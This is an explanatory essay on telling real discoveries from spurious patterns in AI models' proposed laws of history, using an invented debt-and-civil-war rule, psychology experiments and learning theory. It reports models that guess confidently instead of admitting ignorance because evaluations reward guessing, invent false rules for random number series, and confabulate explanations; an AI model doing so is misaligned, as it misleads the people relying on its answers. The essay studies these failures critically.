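# Telling discovery from spurious pattern in AI models' grand claims about history and society

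## What a grand claim about society is and how it can be false

A grand claim about society is a general statement about how societies work or change across many places or periods. People have made such claims for centuries, for example about why empires fall or when revolutions come. Scheidel's *Toward a New Universal History?* traces this genre, called "universal history", up to the recent work of Peter Turchin, who looks for regularities in large databases of past societies. AI models are trained on more historical writing than any scholar could read, and they will now propose a law of history on request. How can we tell whether such a law is a discovery or a pattern created by the way the history is told?

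The debt rule is an invented example of a grand claim, which a model produces when someone asks why large states collapse. The rule is that large states fall into civil war within 30 years of debt service (yearly interest and repayments) passing a third of revenue. According to the model's output, this fits 18 of 20 past states.

To be a discovery, the rule must meet four conditions. The 20 states must really have had the debts and wars that the model lists. Civil war must follow heavy debt more often than it follows light debt. If large states fell into civil war in nine out of ten 30-year stretches regardless of what they owed, we would expect 18 out of 20 even if debt were unrelated to war. The connection must also hold in states that nobody looked at when framing the rule, and it must be possible in principle for a state to break the rule. Debt need not cause the wars, since a reliable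 warning sign would still be useful, as a falling barometer is for storms. The rule also doesn't need a good explanation of why debt should lead to war, though most readers would probably ask for one first.

### What the models are

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of writing, called its training text, to predict the next word. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first pre-train a model by running billions or trillions of examples through it over weeks or months. They then reward it for answers that people prefer and, in fields such as mathematics and programming, for answers that they can verify as correct. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. An agent is a model that uses tools to pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision.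 The historian Jim Clifford (2026) writes in *How Do We Talk about LLMs?* that an agent can work on the files in a folder that the user shares, search the web, write and run code, and keep notes from one session to the next.

Every model also has a knowledge cutoff, and its training text should contain nothing from after that date. OpenAI's page for *GPT-6 Astra*, a model that historians have used heavily, gives the cutoff as 30 April 2026. The training text may cover any earlier event, including every war on the debt rule's list. Asking the model cannot establish whether it does because, as Clifford points out, a model has no record of what its developers trained it on and no access to the texts they used.

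### How the debt rule could fail

The plainest way a grand claim can fail is by getting its facts wrong. A hallucination is a false or invented statement of fact by a model, such as a civil war that never took place or a debt figure with no source. We can partly predict where these errors will occur. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, showed that learning to predict the next word pushes a model towards error on facts that lack repeated support, even if the training text contains no mistakes. In a simplified setting, they derived that the hallucination rate on some kind of fact should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the text. If a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least roughly a fifth of birthdays wrong. It will rarely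 get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times.

For the debt rule, a model is more likely to be right about the dates of famous civil wars, which are like capitals, than about the share of revenue that a sixteenth-century treasury spent on its creditors, which is like a birthday. Readers can check only the dates from memory, so they could miss errors in the debt figures.

Later training and web search reduce the errors, but Kalai and colleagues also found that most of the tests developers use to judge models give no credit for admitting ignorance, so models score better if they guess. In September 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate at 51%, meaning that it guessed on about half of the questions it could not answer correctly. The rate for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 92%.

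Clifford ran into a guess of this sort when he asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable why the Labour Group had won the 1898 election in West Ham, a subject on which he has written a book. The model gave a fluent version of the standard account, which cites new unions and the strike of 1889. It then guessed that some environmental factor had played a part and suggested flooding, but the actual factor was drought. When he gave it the book, it summarised his argument in minutes and raised an objection that no reviewer had made: reformers had already won the London County Council that March, five months before the water ran short, on a promise of municipal gas and water. The model did better because it had the source, but a rule about large states in general needs sources from everywhere. *Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (2026), which compares five tests of models' historical ability, found that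 performance collapsed as the tests moved from Western to global history and from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. Those tests predate the models of autumn 2026, so the size of the drop may have changed.

A grand claim about society can be false even if every fact in it checks out, because the link between the facts can be false. Apophenia means seeing a meaningful connection where the evidence shows none, as when a reader learns that debt rose and war came, and assumes that the debt caused the war. Models make this mistake too. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) found that they inferred causal links between unrelated events that were merely close in time. The same problem arises in ordinary historical argument. Clifford asked several models a loaded question about how rising violence on cotton plantations helped modernise the American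 economy. Gemini Pro 3.1 replied that the cotton picked daily by each enslaved person rose by about 400% between 1800 and 1860, and that violence and coercion alone drove the increase. Claude Fable 5.1 replied that the claim came largely from a 2014 book by Edward Baptist and that other scholars disputed it. A reader can accept that the violence occurred and that picking rose by 400%, yet reject the claim that violence and coercion were the only causes of the increase.

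Overfitting is a different problem. The link is present in the cases studied but missing elsewhere, because the rule matches accidents of those cases. The debt rule uses a third, 30 years and the word "large", but it could have used a quarter, 50 years and the word "maritime". Someone who adjusts all three until the rule fits 18 of 20 states has learned a good deal about those 20 states and perhaps nothing about any other. A comparison with low-debt states of the same period might expose apophenia, but exposing overfitting requires testing the rule on states that weren't used to make it.

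A model can also offer a reason for its rule. Asked why debt leads to civil war, it might answer that creditors squeeze the treasury, the treasury raises taxes, and the elite splits over who should pay. This is plausible, but if the 20 states had shown the reverse, the model could have explained just as easily that a government in debt to its own elite gives that elite a reason to keep it standing. Such reasons may be confabulation, which in psychology means a fluent, sincere-sounding explanation that does not reflect how the conclusion was reached. Some AI researchers use the word for a kind of hallucination. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses it for answers that a model gives without the knowledge to support them, and that vary from one run to the next. According to an interview by Adamantidi (2026), in *AI and the Historian*,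 the Yale historian John Lewis Gaddis has had his students push back on a model's answer and ask how it knows. This is a good habit, but the reply is more text from the same model. A confabulated reason does not support the rule, though the rule may still be true.

Finally, a claim can avoid being proved wrong by ruling nothing out. Two of the 20 states did not fit the rule. A defender might say that the strain of debt came out in other ways in those two, as emigration or a palace coup, and restate the rule to say that heavy debt puts a state under pressure that sooner or later shows itself. All 20 states would then fit, and so would any other state. The original version, which specified a third and 30 years, is falsifiable, meaning that it rules out some possible observation, such as a large state that passes the one-third line and stays at peace for 31 years. The restated version rules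 out no such case, so it gives a finance minister no useful information.

### Priors and likelihood ratios

How much a score of 18 out of 20 should change a reasonable person's belief in a claim depends on the prior probability and the likelihood ratio. The prior probability is how likely the claim was before the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior, expressed as odds, by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after the evidence.

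Suppose one in twenty claims of this kind is true, so the prior odds are 1 to 19. A historian then finds a twenty-first state that passed the debt line and fell into civil war within 30 years. Suppose the chance of civil war was 90% if the rule is true and 30%, the ordinary rate among large states, if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 3, the odds become 3 to 19, and the probability that the rule is true rises from 5% to about 14%. If the state had stayed at peace, the ratio would have been 10% over 70%, or one seventh, and the probability would have dropped below 1%.

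All of these figures are made up, and the result depends heavily on the one that is easiest to forget, the ordinary rate of civil war. If that rate is 80% rather than 30%, the same confirming case has a likelihood ratio of 1.125, and it raises the probability that the rule is true from 5% to a little under 6%.

The same calculation is wrong for the model's own list of 20 states. Multiplying likelihood ratios of 3 for each of the 18 hits and one seventh for each of the two misses gives about 7.9 million, which would outweigh any sensible prior. But this treats the states as independent, although wars spread between neighbours, and, much worse, it ignores how the rule came about. If the model chose the rule because it fitted those states, a false rule chosen in the same way would have fitted them nearly as well, so the likelihood ratio for the whole list could be close to 1.

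### Why ciphers have a quick check and laws of history do not

Historians are getting real results from AI models in 2026, mostly on particular kinds of problems. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, Breen (2026) argues that experts should already have identified the problem, the data should be online, and the work should draw on models' strengths in languages, mathematics and code. He thinks the most important condition is that someone can clearly prove or disprove a proposed solution, and that this is a key part of why reasoning models have had much more success in mathematics than in the humanities. He sees three openings in the humanities: codebreaking, tracing texts through translations and adaptations, and connecting findings from separate small subfields. Breen used GPT-6 Astra to trace a Latin passage by Isaac Newton to the French alchemical text Newton had freely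 translated it from, which appears to be a new identification.

AI has gone furthest in codebreaking. GPT-6 Astra broke a German Enigma message of 10 July 1941 that *Overview of still unbroken 1941 Messages* (Sullivan, Ostwald and Weierud, 2026) still listed in July 2026. Breen attributes the breakthrough to noticing what information was available. The model seems to have found a note by Frode Weierud, one of the list's keepers, about related radio messages in the German federal archives. Weierud could not work out how the model had accessed the files it cited. Amateurs are succeeding too. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that Carter Church, an engineer, used the same model to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours, and needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking or the period. Church asked Satoshi Tomokiyo,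 who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to verify the solution. Tomokiyo said in October that AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September.

We can accept such a solution without trusting the model's account of its methods. The right key turns the message into two dozen lines about where the French and allied troops are. A wrong key would almost certainly produce gibberish, so the likelihood ratio is enormous and the prior hardly matters. The check is weaker for a very short message, because several keys may each produce something readable. A law of history that rests on 20 states has much the same weakness, because many different rules would seem to fit so few cases.

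Breen also tried GPT-6 Astra on *Liber Loagaeth*, a text that may have no solution. The Elizabethan occultist John Dee and his medium Edward Kelley set it down in what Dee believed to be the language of angels. The model concluded that the book is not in code and consists almost entirely of nonsense syllables. So a model can decline to find a pattern, even when the request invites one. But no decoded text can confirm a negative verdict, and the model would have reached the same one if the code were too subtle for it. The verdict also fits Breen's view that Kelley was a charlatan, a view the model could have encountered in its training text. The model also compared the rate of repetition in the text with Dee's diary and concluded that Kelley grew lazier after a certain date. That conclusion is an interpretation of the repetitions, so recounting them would not be enough to confirm it.

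A false version of the debt rule reads as smoothly as a true one. Before anyone can count cases to test it, someone has to decide whether the Fronde, the French revolts of 1648 to 1653, was a civil war, and whether a king's advances from his tax collectors were debt. Then someone has to find the figures. In *Persuasively Wrong*, Zsambok (2026), who works on Turchin's historical database, describes years of labour by many research assistants. Collaborators in Hong Kong hired more than 100 for a single archaeological database. To reduce this work, Turchin's team had language models gather the data. The aim, according to *The Feverish Library* (Reddish, 2026), was to pinpoint the crisis phases of past states systematically. The models collected assassinations, civil wars, uprisings and similar events for 571 past societies, and *Unravelling Hallucinations* (Holder, 2026) describes the work people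 then had to do to check the output. Testing a model's proposed law against data gathered by a model can introduce hallucinations into the evidence.

Academic historians could do some of this checking, but Scheidel's analysis of citations shows that they are largely detached from such work, and an expert who rates a model's theory is in any case judging its plausibility. Developers can't easily train the fault away either, because a computer can't check a law of history the way it can verify a proof, which is what lets them reward a model for a correct one. The cleanest evidence would come from states that have yet to cross the debt rule's threshold, but for a state that crosses it in 2026, the rule's deadline is 2056.

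## Whether models see patterns in noise, as people do

Waiting for new states to cross the debt rule's threshold would take decades, but we can find out much sooner how readily a model reports patterns that are not there. We can test this by giving it null data, made or shuffled so that we know the pattern in question is absent. Psychologists have tested people in similar ways for half a century, and AI researchers have recently adapted some of their tests to language models.

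### False patterns in people

The German psychiatrist Klaus Conrad introduced the word apophenia in a 1958 book on the early stages of schizophrenia. He defined it as an "unmotivated seeing of connections" with "a specific feeling of abnormal meaningfulness". According to *Do delusions have and give meaning?*, Conrad described an opening phase of tension, like an actor's before going on stage. The delusion may then arrive as a revelation, which relieves the patient's sense of impending doom. Later writers also applied the word to healthy people, such as a gambler who sees a run in roulette numbers. Experiments on language models can test only for the false connections, because they record what a model reports, not how a discovery feels.

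In *Novum Organum* (1620), Francis Bacon described the everyday human habit of seeing patterns that aren't there. He wrote that the human understanding tends to suppose "more order and regularity in the world than it finds" and invents parallels for things that have none. He listed this among the Idols of the Tribe, his name for errors rooted in human nature.

In 1976 the psychologists David Hamilton and Robert Gifford led people to see a pattern that wasn't there, in an experiment described in *The Rationality of Illusory Correlation* (Costello, 2019). Participants read 39 statements about how people in two made-up groups behaved. The larger group had 18 good reports and 8 bad ones, and the smaller had 9 good and 4 bad, so 31% of the reports were bad in both. When participants later had to match behaviour to groups, their answers put the bad share at 34% for the larger group and 44% for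 the smaller. In a second experiment good behaviour was rarer than bad, and participants linked it with the smaller group, so a dislike of minorities cannot explain the result. Psychologists call this an illusory correlation, and others have since found it with coloured shapes and marked coins.

Hamilton and Gifford thought that people remember rare behaviour by members of a rare group especially well. Later memory experiments found no such advantage, according to a thesis by Bott, which describes another explanation, the pseudocontingency heuristic. On this account, people notice that one group is common and that good behaviour is common, and infer that the two go together without checking whether they occur in the same cases. They sometimes infer this even when the true association runs the other way. The same shortcut could produce the debt rule. Histories of large states are full of both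 debt and civil war, so a reader might link the two without checking whether the indebted states were the ones that had civil wars.

The better-known claim that people see more false patterns when they lack control has fared badly in later studies. In *Lacking control increases illusory pattern perception* (2008), Jennifer Whitson and Adam Galinsky reported six experiments in which people made to feel they lacked control were more likely to see images in visual noise, false correlations in stock market information, and conspiracies. One way to create this feeling is to have people write about a time when they had no control. *Experimental manipulations of control do not increase illusory pattern perception* (2018) reported seven further experiments that found no such effect, and strong signs that journals had favored successful experiments over failed ones. In *Does Perceived Lack of Control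 Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?* (2020), Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt found no effect on conspiracy beliefs in six more studies, although people who generally felt less in control did hold stronger conspiracy beliefs. Stojanov and Halberstadt pooled published and unpublished studies in *Does lack of control lead to conspiracy beliefs?* (2020) and found an average effect of a twentieth of a standard deviation, opposite to the predicted direction and indistinguishable from zero.

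People do see false patterns, but the popular idea that they see more of them when they lack control may be wrong. Whitson and Galinsky's tests are still useful for comparing people with models, because that comparison doesn't depend on whether the idea is right.

### Finding rules in random numbers

In *The Idola Tribus of AI*, named after Bacon's idols, Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) showed five models the first five numbers of each of 724 series and asked them to state the regularity in one sentence. Some series were perfectly regular, such as arithmetic series, which add the same amount each time. Others were regular except for one number that was off by one. Two hundred were random, and half of those had to increase at every step. OpenAI's model o3 then judged whether each description fitted the numbers. For a random series, answering that it was random also counted as a success.

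All five models succeeded on every arithmetic series. On the 100 unrestricted random series, the success rate was 0% for Meta's Llama 3.3, 8% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 31% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 52% for o3. The last three are reasoning models, so writing out intermediate steps seems to help. Yet o3, acting as judge, rejected 48 of its own 100 answers. Given 54, 74, 24, 5, 23, it proposed reversing the digits of each number and then alternately adding and subtracting 29. This turns 54 into 74, but it turns 74 into 18, where the series has 24. For other series, o3 and o4-mini used atomic numbers, tarot cards, football players and telephone country codes. Wide knowledge may make the problem worse by supplying more material for false rules.

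Some of the errors came from the prompt, which told the models to "explain the regularity in the following number series" and so implied that there was one. Ishikawa and colleagues ran the test again, telling the models that they could answer "random" if they found no significant regularity. Success on the random series rose to 83% for GPT-4.1, 86% for Llama 3.3, 94% for o3 and 97% for o4-mini, but stayed at 30% for Gemini. For four of the five models, then, most of the errors came from being asked for a pattern. The debt rule came from a similar request, since asking why large states collapse presupposes that they have a reason in common. The person asking could easily add that there may be no general reason.

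Allowing the models to answer "random" didn't stop them from finding the perfectly regular series, but it led some to miss near-regularities. In one set of series, the gap between numbers grew by a constant amount, except that one number was off by one. With the new prompt, o4-mini called 59% of these series random. The scoring counted those answers as successes, though the series are plainly not random. A model that made this mistake in history, where almost every tendency has exceptions, would dismiss real tendencies along with false ones.

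We can also use these figures to calculate a likelihood ratio for a model's report of a pattern. With the original prompt, o3 reported a pattern for every arithmetic series and about 72% of the random ones, so the ratio is 1 divided by 0.72, or about 1.4. With the new prompt, it reported one for about 13% of the random series, and the ratio is about 7.7. If one series in twenty were arithmetic and the rest random, a report from o3 would raise the probability of a real pattern from 5% to about 7% with the original prompt and about 29% with the new one. Llama 3.3 never answered "random" to the original prompt, so its ratio was 1 and its reports carried no information. To calculate such a ratio for laws of history, we would need a set of histories whose true laws we already knew.

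The success rates probably overstate how well the models did, because a rule that fits by accident also counts as a success. For the random series 86, 24, 59, 48, 32, o3 described two interwoven sequences, one falling by 27 each time and the other rising by 24. This fits all five numbers, but some constant step connects any two numbers, so the first two numbers in each sequence would fit such a rule whatever they were. Only the fifth number, 32, tests it. The rule predicts 72 for the sixth number, which a random draw from 1 to 99 would almost certainly contradict. If the debt rule is false, it is more likely to fail on new data, like this rule, than to contradict the data it was meant to explain, like the digit-reversing rule.

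### Judging groups, companies and coincidences

Mai, Shao and colleagues compared models with people in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*. They recruited about 100 people for each of three tasks and ran each of nine models 100 times per task. The first task used Hamilton and Gifford's counts, with animals in place of people. Participants read 18 good and 8 bad reports about one community and 9 good and 4 bad about the other, then chose which community a new teammate should come from. In the second task, they chose between shares in two companies, one with 16 good and 8 bad reports and the other with 8 good and 4 bad.

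The third task came from Whitson and Galinsky and had two stories. In one, your boss and the coworker beside you exchange many more emails than usual the day before you learn you were not promoted. In the other, the families of the owners of three rival construction firms have all stayed at your spouse's bed and breakfast. All three firms later raise their prices sharply, and your shares in one of them do well. Participants rated how likely the events were to be connected, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (a great deal), with 4 labelled "uncertain".

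| | Chose the smaller community | Chose the smaller company | Average rating of a connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46% | 40% | 4.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 6% | 4.44 |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 21% | 5.89 |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 9% | 5.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 43% | 6.24 |
| Llama-8B | 17% | 48% | 5.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28% | 37% | 4.14 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 11% | 66% | 5.12 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32% | 30% | 4.58 |
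| Llama-4-Scout | 17% | 23% | 6.46 |
| Average of the models | 15% | 31% | 5.37 |

Mai and colleagues concluded that most of the models were more prone to false patterns than people. The community task seems to support this strongly, since every model chose the smaller community less often than people did. The company task is more mixed, because GPT-5.2 was slightly closer to an even split than people were, and Gemma preferred the smaller company. In the third task, only the DeepSeek model gave lower ratings than people. How to interpret all these results depends on what the right answers were.

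### Whether the larger group was the better choice

The first two tasks treat an even split as the unbiased result because the share of good reports is the same on both sides. But the share in a sample only estimates the share in the whole group, and the estimate is less reliable when the sample is small. Costello gives the example of a feature that a quarter of some population has. A sample of 2 will contain no instance of it 56% of the time, but a sample of 20 only 0.3% of the time. So finding none in 20 is much stronger evidence that a feature is rare than finding none in 2.

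Suppose we start with a uniform prior, which treats every possible rate of good behaviour as equally likely. After K good reports out of N, the best estimate of the true rate is then (K + 1)/(N + 2), by Laplace's rule of succession. This gives 19/28, or 0.679, for the larger community and 10/15, or 0.667, for the smaller one, so preferring the larger community is mildly rational. Because the task forces a choice, someone who applied the rule without error would never choose the smaller one. By that standard, GPT-5.2's 12% is better than people's 46%. The scores are also a poor measure of how strong a preference is, since a slight but steady preference would give the same result as a strong one.

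The rule only partly justifies the participants' answers in 1976. It puts the rate of bad behaviour at 32% for the larger group and 33% for the smaller, a much narrower gap than the 34% and 44% in their answers. Costello suggests that they applied something like the rule but forgot some reports at random, which would shrink both samples and widen the gap.

Mai and colleagues also ran a variant that answers part of the objection. They gave the larger community 16 good and 8 bad reports and left the smaller one with 9 good and 4 bad. The larger community now had the lower share of good reports, 67% against 69%, and the rule of succession also gives a higher estimate for the smaller one, 0.667 against 0.654. Yet the four models they tested chose the smaller community in only 22% to 35% of runs. A uniform prior cannot justify these choices, or the preference for the larger company that three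 of the four models still showed in a similar variant of the company task.

A different prior could favour the larger community. Suppose someone expects good and bad behaviour to be about equally common, as if they had already read three good and three bad reports about each community. Adding those to the counts gives 19/30 for the larger community and 12/19 for the smaller, or 0.633 against 0.632, so the larger one is very slightly better. Something in the wording or labels also counted against the originally smaller community, because GPT-5.2 still chose it only 41% of the time when both communities had 13 reports and equal shares of good ones. But the rise from 12% to 41% is large, and the number of reports must account for much of it. The models could also use proportions when the numbers of reports were equal. Offered 7 good and 6 bad reports against 9 good and 4 bad, GPT-5.2 chose the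 worse community only 29% of the time. The number of reports therefore influences these models, but how much of that influence is a mistake depends on the prior.

The midpoint of the third task raises the same difficulty. A rating above 4 counts as seeing a false pattern, on the grounds that the stories leave the connection uncertain, but the stories do contain some evidence. If three competitors were fixing prices, we would expect them to meet and then raise prices together, so the likelihood ratio is above 1 and "somewhat likely" is a defensible answer. That answer is also not a conspiracy theory. Stojanov and colleagues point out that linking the emails to the promotion may be a starting point for one, but that a conspiracy theory involves a larger story about who is secretly in control.

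The models clearly responded to evidence in variants of the stories. Four models' average ratings fell to between 2.5 and 2.7 when the promotion decision came before the surge of emails and the pricing decisions came before the visits. They rose to between 6.6 and 7 when records showed that the coworker had influenced the promotion committee and that the owners had agreed on prices during their stay. However, GPT-5.2 rated the original stories, which gave grounds only for suspicion, at 6.24, not far below the 6.98 it gave the documented plots. It gave similar ratings across a wider set of ten stories. This small gap is a better reason for concern than the distance from 4, because we can judge it without knowing the right rating for the ambiguous stories.

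### Changing the prompt and the model's internal activity

Asking the models to think step by step narrowed but did not close the gap with people. On average, they had chosen the smaller community 31 percentage points less often than people did, and this difference fell to 20 points. For the companies, it fell from 9 points to 6. Their ratings of a connection had been about 24% higher than people's, and this difference fell to 11%.

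The researchers also tried a stronger reminder. For the communities and companies, they told the models to work out the proportion of good reports and that the totals were irrelevant. For the coincidences, they told the models to consider other explanations and acknowledge uncertainty. The DeepSeek model then chose the two communities equally often, but Llama-8B still chose the smaller one only 25% of the time and Gemma only 24%. These two small models may have had trouble counting the reports, which would be a different problem from seeing a false pattern.

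To find out what the reminder changed inside the three models, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features. They labelled each feature from the words that activated it most. In the community task, the reminder increased the activity of features for bad behaviour by 9% to 17%. In the coincidence task, it increased the activity of features for weighing evidence and considering alternatives, and reduced the activity of features for story details. A dummy reminder of about the same length did not have the same effect, so the extra text alone does not explain the change.

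They then removed the reminder and imposed the ten largest of these changes directly on the models' activity. Llama-8B's choice of the smaller community rose from 17% to 35%, and its average rating of the coincidences fell from 5.94 to 4.48. This suggests that the features help produce the answers. But changing ten random features also moved the results, to 29% and 5.31. On the community question, the random features had two-thirds of the effect of the chosen ones, so the experiment doesn't isolate a mechanism for false patterns. It also covers only three small models, which may work differently from the large models that people ask about history.

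### From toy groups to states

The newest model in either experiment, GPT-5.2, dates from December 2025, and OpenAI and its rivals have since released much stronger models. The rates could be lower in those models, but greater ability does not guarantee it, since GPT-5.2 rated the coincidences higher than any of the three older OpenAI models did. GPT-6 Astra declined to find a pattern in *Liber Loagaeth*, but that is a single case.

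The number of reports could matter a good deal in history, because historians have written much more about Rome or Britain than about most of the states that a universal law must cover. A model that gives too much weight to this number might mistake whatever was common in the best-documented states for a feature of states in general. Neither experiment tested this. Some communities and companies had more reports than others, but the models were shown every report. A model's training text doesn't come as a list of reports, and nobody can count how many accounts of each state influenced an answer.

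The tests also use numbers, animals and unnamed companies, chosen so that prior knowledge would be of little use. On a historical question, a model can draw on everything it has read about debt and revolution. This knowledge could help it reject absurd rules, but it could also supply the false pattern. Research on people suggests this danger is real. Costello describes a 1967 study in which diagnosticians saw patients' drawings paired with diagnoses. They reported that the shape of a drawn head was associated with worries about intelligence, as they had expected, although the data contained no such association.

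A similar test of the debt rule would keep each state's real debt but reassign the civil wars among the states at random, and would remove names and dates so that a model could not recall what really happened. Any rule linking debt to war that the model still reported would be false. Running agents on shuffled survey data comes close to this test, because an agent has to choose how to analyse the numbers as well as what to conclude from them.

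## Why searching a few histories turns up false laws

Suppose the model got every fact about its 20 states right, and debt has nothing to do with civil war. The debt rule could still fit 18 of the 20 states by luck if the model considered enough rules before choosing it. That would be overfitting, and we can calculate how much searching it takes.

### How often a worthless rule fits

Suppose a separate fair coin toss decides whether each of the 20 states has a civil war, and a rule unrelated to the tosses predicts war or peace for each state. The tosses can fall in 2^20, or 1,048,576, equally likely ways. The rule gets all 20 states right in one of these, exactly 19 right in 20, and exactly 18 right in 190. So it gets at least 18 right in 211 of the 1,048,576 cases, or about 1 in 5,000.

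This would be strong evidence for the debt rule if someone had picked the rule before looking at the states. But if a model tries 10,000 unrelated rules, an average of about two will get at least 18 right, and the chance that at least one does is 87%. Combining ten quantities (debt, taxes, grain prices and so on), ten thresholds, ten time limits and ten kinds of state is enough to produce 10,000 rules. Each defensible choice in handling the data, such as whether to count the Fronde as a civil war, multiplies that number.

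Suppose there is a 5% chance that the 10,000 rules include a true law, and that a true law would certainly score at least 18. On average, there would then be 0.05 true laws for every two false rules that fit, so a rule that fits has about a 2% chance of being the true law.

These figures assume an even chance of war. If the chance were 80%, a rule that predicted war everywhere would get at least 18 right 21% of the time, without any searching. If it were 30%, the same rule would do so about once in 26 million tries. The 87% also assumes that the rules are unrelated, so that knowing whether one fits doesn't help predict whether another does. The 10,000 combinations above are related, since thresholds of 33% and 35% would sort most states the same way. The average number of false fits would still be two, but they would come in clusters, so the chance of finding at least one would be lower.

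In practice, nobody knows how many rules were tried before a model arrived at its answer. If an agent tests rules by running code, someone could count them from the record it leaves, but a model that answers from memory leaves no such record. The historians it learned from had also already done some of the searching.

### How many cases a rule needs

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) explains a theorem by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about how well a rule that fits the past without exception must do on new cases. The theorem assumes that the past cases are independent draws from some large pool, and that future cases will come from the same pool. A rule's error is the share of the pool that it gets wrong.

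Call a rule bad if its error is more than ε. The chance that a bad rule gets one case right is below 1 − ε, so the chance that it gets m independent cases right is below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). With b bits (zeros and ones) we can write at most 2^b different rules. The chance that at least one bad rule fits every case is no more than the sum of the bad rules' separate chances, so it is below 2^b × e^(−εm). If we set this equal to δ, the risk we are willing to run, and solve for ε, we get

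ε = (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the set that fits all m cases has an error of at most ε.

Ten bits can specify about 1,000 rules. With 20 states and a 5% risk, the bound on a rule's error rate is then about 50%, no better than a coin flip. For a 50-bit rule, we would need about 377 cases to bring the bound down to 10%. Twenty cases are too few even without a search, because a single rule fixed in advance that fitted all 20 states would still have a bound of 15%.

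The debt rule has two exceptions, so this bound does not cover it. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a version for rules that make errors, in which the true error is at most the observed error plus a margin, the square root of (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2m). For a 10-bit rule that fits 18 of 20 states, the observed error is 0.10 and the margin is 0.50, so the bound is 0.60. Because of the square root, a 50-bit rule now needs about 1,883 cases for a margin of 10 percentage points.

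These are worst-case limits. A bound of 0.60 means that the debt rule's fit can't rule out an error rate of 60%, though the actual rate may be lower. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, notes that such limits are often too pessimistic for real problems. He also warns that they describe how a method will probably perform, as judged before the data come in, so the 95% is not the probability that a particular rule is good.

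A low bound on the error would not show that debt matters, since a rule can also have a low error because civil war is common everywhere. The bound also may not apply to the state a finance minister serves in 2026, which has a central bank and a bond market and hardly comes from the same pool as a seventeenth-century monarchy.

### When 20 states are fewer than 20 cases

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs across several hundred societies. Francis Galton asked how many of the societies were independent cases. Societies copy their neighbours and inherit customs from common ancestors, so ten societies that share two customs may provide only one independent case. Researchers now call this Galton's problem.

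Suppose the 20 states form five groups, and the states in each group ran up debts together and fell into civil war together. The 20 states then amount to only five coin tosses, and a worthless rule that treats all states in a group alike has a 1 in 32 chance of fitting all 20. A model that tried 100 unrelated rules of this kind would find a perfect fit 96% of the time. For a 10-bit rule, the first bound above would be almost 2, which is useless because an error can't exceed 1. Real states are less closely linked than this, so 20 of them are probably worth more than five independent cases but fewer than 20.

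The effect can be large even with many more countries. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, simulated data on 236 nations in which two quantities had no effect on each other, but nearby nations tended to have similar values of each. An ordinary regression, which fits a line to the data, should produce a false link in about 5% of such datasets. It produced one in up to 77% when location explained 80% of the variation in both quantities, and in 36% when shared cultural ancestry explained that much. For location, common remedies such as adjusting for latitude or language family still left the rate above 50%.

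Claessens and colleagues also reviewed 100 highly cited articles. Only 42% of those on economic development, and 8% of those on cultural values, contained at least one analysis that tried to deal with the problem. When they repeated 12 published analyses with controls for geographic and linguistic closeness, half of the results were compatible with no association. A model trained on this literature may repeat such associations as established findings.

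One remedy is to choose societies that had little to do with each other. Anthropologists compiled a sample of 186 cultures for this purpose, but choosing this way leaves fewer cases and does not remove all the connections. It also would not solve the problem, described in *Parasites and politics*, that many traits vary together. Heavily indebted states probably also had large armies and high taxes, so a rule about armies or taxes could fit about as well as the debt rule.

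### Whether more data would help

Calude and Longo (2016) argue in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* that any large enough database must contain regular patterns, even if a random process produced it. They were replying to Chris Anderson of *Wired* magazine, who wrote in 2008 that "with enough data, the numbers speak for themselves" and that correlation could replace theory.

Their argument uses Ramsey theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how large something must be before some order is unavoidable. If each decade of a country's history is classed as war or peace, eight decades can run peace, war, war, peace, peace, war, war, peace, with no three evenly spaced decades of the same kind. Any sequence of nine decades must contain three such decades. If war fills the ninth decade in this example, the third, sixth and ninth are all war, and a historian might suspect a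 thirty-year cycle. If the ninth is peaceful, the first, fifth and ninth are all peaceful. Similar theorems cover longer runs and relations among many variables.

Calude and Longo call a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database. They show that nearly all long strings of symbols are random, meaning that no program can compress them much, and conclude that the vast majority of correlations are spurious.

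The theorems are sound, but this conclusion goes too far. Nearly all possible strings are random, but historical records are not a random choice from them, because real processes produced those records. A pattern that could also turn up in random data may still be real in the data we have. The theorems also guarantee only that some pattern exists, so they don't show whether a particular link between debt and war is false. The conjectured upper limit on the record length needed to guarantee 20 evenly spaced years of the same kind is 2^400 years, and the proven limit is far higher. Searching through rules produces false laws from much smaller records, so it is the more serious worry for history.

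They also argue against predicting by analogy with the past. If 100 numbered balls start in one of two urns, and every second one ball chosen at random switches urns, all the balls will eventually be back in the first urn. But on average this takes about three trillion times the age of the universe. A society has far more than 100 parts, so we can't expect its exact state to recur. But the debt rule needs only two rough features to recur, which can happen often.

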